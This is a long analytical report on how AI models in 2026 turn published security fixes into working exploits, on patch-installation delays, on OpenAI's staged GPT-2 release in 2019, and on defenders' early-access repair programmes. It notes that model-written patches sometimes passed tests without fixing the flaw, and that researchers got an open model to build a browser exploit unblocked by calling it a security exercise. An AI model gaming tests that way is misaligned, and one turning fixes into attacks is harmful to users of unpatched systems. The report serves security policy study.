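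Most attacks exploit known flaws (n-days) that companies haven't patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Until recently, turning a fix into an attack was slow work for a small number of experts. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it exploited, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. If AI cuts those weeks to hours, a programme such as Glasswing also makes every flaw it fixes easier to attack on machines that have not yet installed the fix.

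### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave six of the company's models 18 recent fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The models saw the changed code but not Mozilla's description of the flaw, and had no internet access. They first had to crash the unpatched version, to prove they had located the flaw, and then build a working exploit.

Mythos Preview triggered the crash for 14 of the 18 fixes and built exploits for eight, all in roughly 12 hours. The first exploit took just under an hour. Firefox released the version containing that fix 18 days after the fix was published, and the median wait across all 18 fixes was 19 days. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because it downloads its own updates and only needs a restart to apply them.

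Windows is harder to attack this way because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program. Mythos Preview caused a crash for 18 of 21 fixes to the Windows kernel and built eight exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The exploits cost an average of about $2,000. SecurityWeek reports that all eight were ready within 18 hours. Axios reports 5.7 hours for the slowest exploit, but that is probably the time for the slowest crash, since all 18 crashes came within six hours.

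Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these, and one of its eight full exploits used a flaw rated unlikely. Organisations that use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait may therefore be delaying the wrong ones.

Anthropic's public models did much worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits, even with their safeguards off. Opus 4.8, the strongest of them, built two for Firefox and none for Windows. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each for Firefox, and the others built none. The gap was much smaller for causing crashes, which Opus 4.8 did for 11 of the Firefox fixes and 15 of the Windows ones. So in June, withholding Mythos Preview still denied most attackers a fast way to turn fixes into exploits, which gave users more time to install the fixes.

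These exploits were not complete attacks. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Attackers would also have to find victims and avoid detection. But the numbers may already be out of date. In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had built 948 working exploits for flaws in the Linux kernel, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

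### Epoch's test with an open model

By October, a model that anyone could download was able to attack the whole Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments at Epoch AI with GLM-5.3. Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. The experiments tested whether GLM-5.3 could recognise these fixes and use them to attack the current release.

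For each release, the model received that version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the release date. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model worked without help after a first instruction to look for unshipped fixes. It had up to 48 hours to produce a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor would only have to open the page. Such an attack could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

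GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers called the task a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, stopped them.

The six-out-of-six result counts releases, so single attempts may fail more often. The releases were also not independent tests, because all the attacks on the most recent versions needed the same additional flaw, which Mozilla did not know about. Epoch reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks substantially harder, but it is not known whether GLM-5.3 could break into the new version.

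The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. It spent about another $100,000 on Chrome without producing a comparable attack. Ament and colleagues do not conclude that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

The results do not show whether GLM-5.3 is better or worse than Mythos Preview at turning fixes into attacks. Epoch's task was harder than Anthropic's because it involved the whole browser, but easier because the model could choose among many fixes instead of being assigned one at a time.

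*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla found signs that GLM-5.3 could use some published fixes to exploit flaws that stronger models had discovered. In these cases, defenders found the flaw with a restricted model, and the published fix then made it exploitable by a weaker one.

Epoch's experiment also contains evidence against Rescorla's argument, described earlier, which would suggest leaving some of these flaws alone because attackers might never find them. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 rediscovered the unpublished Firefox flaw by itself in every attempt on the most recent versions. This is only one flaw and one experimental set-up, but keeping quiet about a flaw like this offers almost no protection once attackers have the model. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher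 Himanshu Anand says the usual 90-day deadline for fixing a reported flaw assumes that the person who reported it is probably the only one who has found it, which he thinks is no longer true.

### How long installation takes

Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, is probably faster than usual. Xiao and colleagues say that it typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. They say that companies usually take many weeks or months to fix flaws in their systems. Landolt and colleagues assumed nine weeks in their game, which is within that range.

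Organisations have reasons to install fixes slowly. Axios notes that they often have to test a fix first, in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. Industrial controls and medical devices may have set maintenance periods, or software that only the supplier can change. Epoch's researchers worry most about routers and smartphones, where updates often take weeks or months.

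An example shows what these differences mean. Suppose 100,000 machines run a faulty program, and each day a constant share $q$ of the machines still exposed install the fix. The number exposed after $t$ days is

$$100{,}000 \times (1-q)^t.$$

The rates in the table are invented, although the first is roughly how fast devices would be patched if every device installed each fix as soon as Autopatch offered it.

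| Share of exposed machines updated each day | Exposed after 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% (nine in ten within a week) | 10,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 5% (half within two weeks) | 69,800 | 21,500 | 1,000 |
| 1% (half within ten weeks) | 93,200 | 74,000 | 40,500 |

At a patching rate of 5 per cent a day, an attacker who needs 59 days, the time WannaCry took to appear, finds about 4,900 machines still exposed. An attacker who needs two days finds about 90,000. An organisation that was reasonably safe can therefore become an easy target even if it patches as quickly as before. Some attackers are already this quick. Digital Today reports real attacks on two programming tools, Langflow 20 hours after its flaw became public and Marimo less than 10 hours after.

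The formula underestimates how long the slowest organisations stay exposed because it assumes everyone eventually installs the fix. A machine whose supplier has gone out of business stays exposed for as long as it runs. For such a machine, publishing the fix could do only harm, unless its owner can protect it another way, such as by taking it off the internet.

### Faster updates or a longer restriction

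A window is useful for repairs only if people install the fixes before it closes. Suppose the fix in the example ships 60 days before attackers get a model that can turn it into an attack, and each day people install it on 1 per cent of the machines still exposed. When attackers get the model, 54,700 machines are still exposed. Another 60 days of restriction would reduce that number to 29,900. Doubling the installation rate to 2 per cent a day would reduce it to 29,800 with no extra restriction.

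Faster installation has two further advantages over a longer restriction. A hospital can update faster even if a rival's release cuts the restriction short. Faster installation also keeps reducing exposure long after the restriction ends, whereas a longer restriction helps only with fixes released before then. Once the restriction ends, attackers can start on each new fix the day it appears. The average machine then waits 100 days for its fix at an installation rate of 1 per cent a day, and 50 days at 2 per cent.

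Other things being equal, defenders with early access would do better to start with systems that update slowly and leave browsers until later. If 1 per cent of machines install a fix each day, a fix released a week before the window closes leaves 93 per cent of them exposed when it closes.

Browser makers have responded by shipping fixes sooner. By June, Mozilla had moved Firefox's small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Since September it has also released new main versions every two weeks instead of every month. Sneddon (2026) reported this change in advance in *Firefox is getting updates twice as fast from September*. A Mozilla director called the faster schedule an "experiment", according to TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* (2026). Chrome now ships weekly updates too.

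A simple calculation gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment, goes out in the next update, and takes an attacker two days to exploit. If updates come every $T$ days, the average time for which attackers have an exploit and users have no fix is

$$\frac{(T-2)^2}{2T}$$

days, or about 12 days with an update every four weeks and 1.8 days with one every week. In practice, fixes may miss the next update because browsers need several days of testing before release. The weekly schedule also did not stop Epoch's attacks. All six of the releases that GLM-5.3 broke into came out after Mozilla had sped up.

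Mozilla is also trying to reveal less about the bugs it fixes. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that it hides the details of security bugs until most users have updated. Antipov reports that it has also gone back to keeping regression tests secret until the fix ships. These small programs check whether an old bug has returned, and they can reveal how the bug works. Keeping them secret may slow attackers down, but it won't stop the strongest models. Mythos Preview built eight exploits even though Xiao and colleagues had removed the regression tests from the material they gave it.

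Another plan, from Mozilla, is to publish fixes for different layers of protection at different times, so that attackers who read them learn only part of what they need. Taking over a browser usually requires at least two flaws, one to run code inside it and one to escape the sandbox. Attackers would have to find the missing flaw themselves, after Mozilla had searched for it with the best models available. That should stop many of them, although GLM-5.3 did find a missing flaw in the most recent versions Epoch tested. Mozilla has not announced a date for the change and says it does not want to slow down repairs.

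Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. But closed source code did not protect Windows from Mythos Preview, and hiding a fix before release does not protect a customer who installs it three months later. Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws, by rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust that prevent common memory errors, or by adding protections that block a whole class of exploits at once. Software built this way needs fewer urgent fixes, which would matter most for machines that cannot be updated quickly, but developers must first replace the old software.

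## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

It is too early to know how the restrictions of 2026 will turn out. The staged release of GPT-2, the first well-known attempt to hold back a language model, ended seven years ago, and its developer, OpenAI, published unusually full records. OpenAI feared convincing fake text rather than hacking, but it made the same argument developers make now, that other people would eventually reproduce the model and a delay would give everyone time to prepare.

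### What OpenAI feared

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

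OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It released a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and fraudulent emails. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected few organisations to do so at first.

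In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and had not yet planned a series of releases. MIT Technology Review reports that the company changed its position in May and began publishing larger versions one at a time while selected research institutions studied the full model.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text |
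| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First report on social impacts, and a model contract for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, and an updated report |

OpenAI's reasons for releasing larger versions of GPT-2 changed over the year. In May, it thought many other groups could already train a model similar to the 355-million-parameter version. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) covered the final step on 5 November. By then other developers had published larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the research community one complete example of a staged release.

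### What the nine months produced

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) gives the fullest account of the release. OpenAI gave four institutions early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute studied extremist uses, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect the model's text. Each contract took a long time to negotiate. Partners had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting them, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds.

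The Cornell researchers first used articles that a person had picked from GPT-2's output. In one group, 72 per cent of readers found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A second study used output that nobody had selected. Each of the three larger versions generated 300 stories from the opening of a Times article about a North Korean ship, and 200 people per version each read one. They rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score out of ten. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

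OpenAI took this as a reason to publish the full model, since it was hardly more convincing than the version already public. But OpenAI had published that version in August, and the second Cornell study is dated October. The larger jump in credibility came with the August release. At that point OpenAI had only the first results, which it said made it more cautious about releasing language models. A developer that compares each version only with the one before can end up releasing a dangerous model through a series of small steps that each look harmless.

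The detectors improved, though not enough. The simple detector from May was right about 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 74 per cent for the largest, on a test where guessing would be right half the time. Those figures rose to 97 and 93 per cent when each word was drawn only from the model's 40 most likely next words. The November detector, which OpenAI built from a language model called RoBERTa, was right about 95 per cent of the time on text from the full GPT-2. However, a detector trained on text generated with one setting could do no better than chance on text generated with another, so OpenAI had to train its detector on text from several settings.

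Even 95 per cent accuracy is too low for a website to remove posts automatically. Suppose a site receives a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of the GPT-2 posts but also flag 49,500 posts by real people, so about five in six flags would be wrong. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about nine in ten flags would be correct, and OpenAI thought a working system would need at least that level of accuracy. It advised websites to also use information about the accounts, such as how many share an internet address and how quickly they write.

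The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The copies picked up each ideology's vocabulary and produced fairly consistent propaganda, with occasional lapses. In a small test, a detector from another research group missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing. The researchers argued that if it flagged even one or two per cent of a network's posts, an expert would have grounds for suspicion. This is a sensible way to use a weak detector, provided that it wrongly flags far fewer than one in a hundred human-written posts.

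OpenAI also monitored forums with a history of organising disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but no working code and only a few explicit plans. Most of these people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement prompted the discussion, which would mean that OpenAI's warning attracted some of the people it was worried about. The monitoring could not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

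### How long replication took

The day after the announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that replicating the model would cost about $50,000 for a month of rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a replication to take at least a couple of months and welcomed the extra time. But he thought a foreign government trying to influence an election could easily spend $100,000, while small organisations that wanted to study or resist such a campaign could not.

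Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made the first well-known attempt to replicate GPT-2. On 6 June he announced that he had trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him a week on a very large computing cluster, the expensive part of the project, through a free research programme that required no formal qualifications.

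A week later, after long conversations with OpenAI staff and other researchers, Leahy decided against publishing. He still disagreed with much of OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2, but he had come to think that researchers should start respecting one another's safety concerns before a truly dangerous model came along. His copy was also much worse than he had believed. *Addendum* reports that it scored 109 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2 (lower is better). Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had published in February, but he thought its faults were easy to fix and that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better model. He later co-founded the AI research group EleutherAI, and Wikiwand's *Connor Leahy* lists him as US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI.

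The successful public copy came from Brown University in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, report that two master's students with no experience in language modelling trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. Google again provided the computing, which was worth about $50,000, at the low end of Howard's estimate. The students rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as OpenAI had done, and adapted the code of Grover, another group's text generator. They published the weights because so many others could train a similar model, and because they thought large models were the best tool for detecting fake text. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, now lists the episode as a security case, since a skilled attacker with enough computing power could have done the same.

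The full model's head start therefore lasted six months rather than nine. OpenAI also published the 774-million version in August, and readers found its text almost as credible as the full model's. For about the last two of those nine months, the company was withholding very little that people could not get elsewhere. Six months is within the range that researchers have measured for hacking ability in 2026, although a single case from 2019 can hardly establish a pattern.

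Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar models. It still could find out little about how far their replications had got, because researchers usually keep unpublished work private. In the terms of Commey's model, OpenAI chose a delay without knowing how quickly anyone would find a substitute.

### Grover and the argument for releasing generators

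In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence presented Grover, whose largest version was the same size as GPT-2. Given a headline, a date and the name of a website, Grover writes a matching news article. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman et al., 2019), people rated how trustworthy articles seemed on a scale up to 3. Propaganda by human writers scored 2.19, and Grover's rewritten versions scored 2.42.

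The researchers then tested whether language models could spot Grover's articles. Each model trained on 5,000 of them and a large supply of real news. Grover was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the best of the other models. A generator's small errors accumulate as it writes, and the methods that reduce those errors leave traces of their own, which a model similar to the generator can recognise. Zellers and colleagues concluded that researchers should publish strong generators, because defenders need them.

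Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that he thought the danger was small because Grover's news was not good enough to do much damage without a lot of human help. The largest version cost only $35,000 to train, so he expected a serious propagandist to train a bigger one. He published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. He was not satisfied with this process, because checking applicants took a long time and his group had made up the rules by itself.

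OpenAI replied that publishing a generator helps attackers too, and that defences can fail. Its own tests also weakened the technical argument for publishing, because RoBERTa, which does not generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a version of GPT-2 of equal capacity did. RoBERTa needed samples of that output to learn from, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 from each version in May without releasing the larger models. This approach fails if attackers first train a model further on their own material. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of its simple detector fell to 76 per cent. Outsiders needed the weights to generate such samples and train a detector on them.

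### A needless alarm, publicity or a rehearsal

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking attention. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar said the company was spreading fear and preventing other scientists from checking its work. Mark Riedl, another researcher, said that withholding the model made it seem more special and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, on condition that they wait to publish. The Next Web called this normal practice and was more critical of the headlines that followed, since GPT-2 was mostly an existing method with more computing power.

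None of this shows what OpenAI's motives were, because a sincere warning would have attracted the same attention. Commercial motives did influence the company's later thinking about releases. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, quoted in Willison (2026), chief executive Sam Altman proposed publishing a model similar to GPT-3, partly to make it harder for new competitors to raise money. But the email came three years after GPT-2 and is about publishing a model, not withholding one, so it is weak evidence about 2019. Howard replied to the critics in February 2019 that most of them had not engaged with what OpenAI's researchers had written about misuse, and this seems fair.

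A better objection is that the danger was small and secrecy was the wrong remedy. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang distinguishes destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored picture, whereas knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. Zhang therefore wanted as many people as possible to see what GPT-2 could do, though he would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. The Gradient's rival essay, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, replies that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

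The Cornell results give Zhang's argument little support, at least over a few months. GPT-2 had been in the news since February, but when readers in the second study explained their ratings, none suggested that a machine had written the story. A number of them did suspect fake news, and many could not follow the story's logic. One noticed that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others explained away the mistakes they found, or judged the story by whether it sounded plausible. The researchers did not ask directly whether a machine was the author, so some readers may have wondered without saying so.

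OpenAI's documents mostly support the view that this was a rehearsal. In February the company hoped to start a discussion about publication norms, and by November it was completing the schedule to set an example. The rehearsal had some effect. Grover's developers also released their models in steps, the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and Leahy gave up his plan to publish. But the students at Brown did not follow the norm, and that was enough to make the full capability public.

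Researchers continued to recommend staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes having a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors don't have to fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) warns that a staged release can fail if somebody leaks the model. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service before publishing the weights, which leaked after 12 days.

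After GPT-2, OpenAI moved away from publishing the weights of its language models. In 2025 it was preparing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, according to Lambert's *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*. Early that year, Altman said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights (quoted in Willison, 2025), though he added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed.

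### Did the delay reduce any harm?

These records cannot establish whether the delay prevented harm, and the effect was probably small. OpenAI found little misuse, but for most of the time it was monitoring, only the smaller versions were public. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Propagandists may have found human writers cheap enough, or the serious ones may have avoided detection. Nobody can compare the outcome with what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model on the first day. If misuse of the full model would have been as rare as OpenAI's monitoring suggests, a delay could have prevented hardly any harm.

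The effect of withholding the model is also hard to separate from the effect of announcing it. Much of the defensive work came from people outside OpenAI's partnerships, who used the small version or built their own generators. A team including Sebastian Gehrmann made a tool that highlights unlikely words, which raised untrained readers' success at spotting fake text from 54 to 72 per cent. Zellers and colleagues credit OpenAI with drawing attention to the problem. They might have worked just as hard if OpenAI had published everything in February with the same warning. The partners' studies of the full model before its release did depend on the delay, but they mostly measured the danger instead of reducing it.

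The larger test came later, when machine-written text from much stronger models spread around the world. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three years after the full GPT-2 and almost four after the announcement. By then the detectors of 2019 were probably of little use, because they had learned to recognise particular models and settings, and OpenAI had found that text from larger models was harder to detect. OpenAI also expected detectors that examine only the text to fail eventually, as generators came to write exactly as people do. Even before ChatGPT, in a student project from December 2021, Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) found ways to mislead Grover's detector by making targeted changes to news articles (*Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover*).

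Checks on accounts had a better chance of lasting, because they don't depend on which model wrote the text. But social media companies were already using them against human spammers before GPT-2, so they weren't a result of the delay. The main things that survived from 2019 were procedures, such as the contracts for sharing models and the habit of testing for misuse before release.

This counts against the idea that a year or two of delay is enough. The announcement gave people almost four years' warning of convincing machine-written text, and OpenAI withheld the full model for only nine months of that. The main difficulty was that nobody knew how to build a detector for such text that would keep working, and withholding GPT-2 for longer would not have solved that.

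In a retrospective essay discussed in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, argues that people can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when. He now warns against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, but still wants governments to monitor AI's effects systematically. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how anyone could by then train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on rented hardware in an hour and a half. OpenAI had published that version from the start, so the $20 is not the cost of training the model it withheld, but it shows how cheap this kind of model had become.

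### What the restrictions of 2026 copied

Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei were three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, and they later helped found Anthropic. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, like OpenAI's partnerships, gave selected organisations early access to a model its developer considered dangerous, although Anthropic did not plan to publish the weights afterwards. Z.ai's two-week delay was closer to the 2019 pattern because it ended in full publication. The important difference from 2019 is that a software maker with early access to Mythos Preview can find a flaw and remove it, and the repair still works when attackers get an equally good model. OpenAI's partners could study how GPT-2 fooled readers, but they could not use it to make readers harder to fool, and a detector trained on GPT-2 became less useful with each new generator. A few months of early access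 can therefore achieve more against software flaws than it did against fake text, as long as people install the repairs.

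## What software defenders achieved with early access in 2026

Anthropic started Project Glasswing so that defenders could repair software before attackers had a model like Mythos Preview. The company withheld the model because it could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and because Anthropic did not yet have safeguards to stop customers from misusing it. The flaws that defenders have found and repaired since April are the most direct evidence of how they use the time a restriction gives them, although most of the figures come from the companies doing the work.

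### Who got access, and when

About 50 organisations had access at first. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The new organisations included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people, and it expects many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

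The expansion answered part of an early criticism. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noted in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that the first partners were mostly large technology companies. Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make the equipment that controls power grids and factories, did not appear to be among them. The institute also could not tell how much of the $100 million in credits would reach open-source projects, which let anyone read and reuse their code and often depend on volunteers. Anthropic gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Quartz (2026) reports that in May the company also changed its rules on what partners could disclose, amid pressure from lawmakers and others who argued that restricting access to the findings could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage.

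Most companies had to wait until 21 August to use the restricted technology. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they cannot give the model their own instructions, such as a request for an exploit. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which partly matched the restricted technology, about a week after these customers gained access. The first Glasswing partners had almost five months before that release.

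OpenAI runs similar schemes. Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted security professionals models with fewer restrictions. Through Project Daybreak, which it announced in June, OpenAI works with partners to find and repair flaws. The programmer jyn says Glasswing and Daybreak have done a lot of good, but thinks getting fixes onto the machines that need them is harder than writing them.

### From suspected flaw to repair in open-source software

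Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws and publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November, its models had produced 37,966 candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has yet checked.

Candidate flaws can reach a program's maintainers by two routes. In the first, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges its severity and writes a report. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2 per cent), but maintainers had received reports on only 1,862. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report every confirmed flaw. In the second route, Anthropic sends its findings straight to maintainers, sometimes because they have asked for everything it has. It had sent 3,225 such reports, some of which may be false alarms. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports sent by both routes and fixed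 629 of the flaws.

The Openwall security mailing list (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures from 22 May. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* gives the number of reports checked by then.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after a check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without a check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
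| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The share of reported flaws that have been fixed has doubled since May, but the number without a fix has tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Over that period, maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week, while the total reported grew by about 149 a week. At 23 fixes a week, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real backlog is smaller because some of the reports are wrong.

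In May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic said at the time that this was because most of the reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people receiving the reports were already overloaded. The first reason no longer applied by November, when all 1,596 flaws reported before 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of them. Anthropic has since withdrawn or merged some reports, so the maximum may be slightly higher.

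### Companies that repair their own code

Companies with paid engineers have moved much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in version 150 of its Firefox browser, and rated 180 of them high severity. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the company fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. More than 100 people contributed code. In April alone, Mozilla fixed two thirds as many flaws as the maintainers of 680 projects fixed by November in response to Anthropic's reports. Firefox is also open-source, so the difference depends more on who does the work than on whether the code is public.

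Microsoft's largest months for security fixes came later. In September it fixed nearly 1,000 flaws, about ten times the normal load. In October it fixed 1,413, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). Its total for the year has passed 4,000. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the previous record for a whole year was 1,261, in 2020. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Its customers' security teams have more updates to test as a result.

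Other Glasswing partners mostly report their progress as the number of flaws they found. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and the partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic did not say how many of those the partners had repaired.

A company can repair its own code quickly because it controls every step. Mozilla assigned copies of the model to particular files and had them write a test case to trigger each suspected flaw. It then removed duplicates and passed the rest to its own engineers, who were already helping to improve the search. An outside firm examining an open-source project has to reproduce the flaw in unfamiliar code, check whether a fix already exists and explain the problem to a maintainer, who must verify it again. In May Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers had asked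 it to send reports more slowly.

Disclosure deadlines do little to speed up repairs. Anthropic follows the usual practice of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner, but allows exceptions. In June, Garrity found ten flaws that Anthropic had still not published after 90 days. In Arora and colleagues' model, a deadline works because it makes a slow company spend more on repairs. A volunteer maintainer with a full-time job elsewhere cannot respond that way, and publishing the unrepaired flaw would mostly help attackers.

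Anthropic's latest response to its review backlog is a free, opt-in scanner for open-source maintainers. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had been able to check only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Maintainers who use the scanner no longer wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but they have to sort real flaws from false alarms themselves.

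AI can both find flaws and write fixes, but engineers still have to check the fixes. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six complex, high-impact flaws under various conditions. Both had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The six flaws were harder than most, and better models have come out since, so current success rates are probably higher. Anthropic still requires a person to approve every fix that its scanning product for businesses suggests.

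### What the critics counted

The harshest assessment comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counts 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, and only 15 new fixes since September, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had not responded when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported these numbers.

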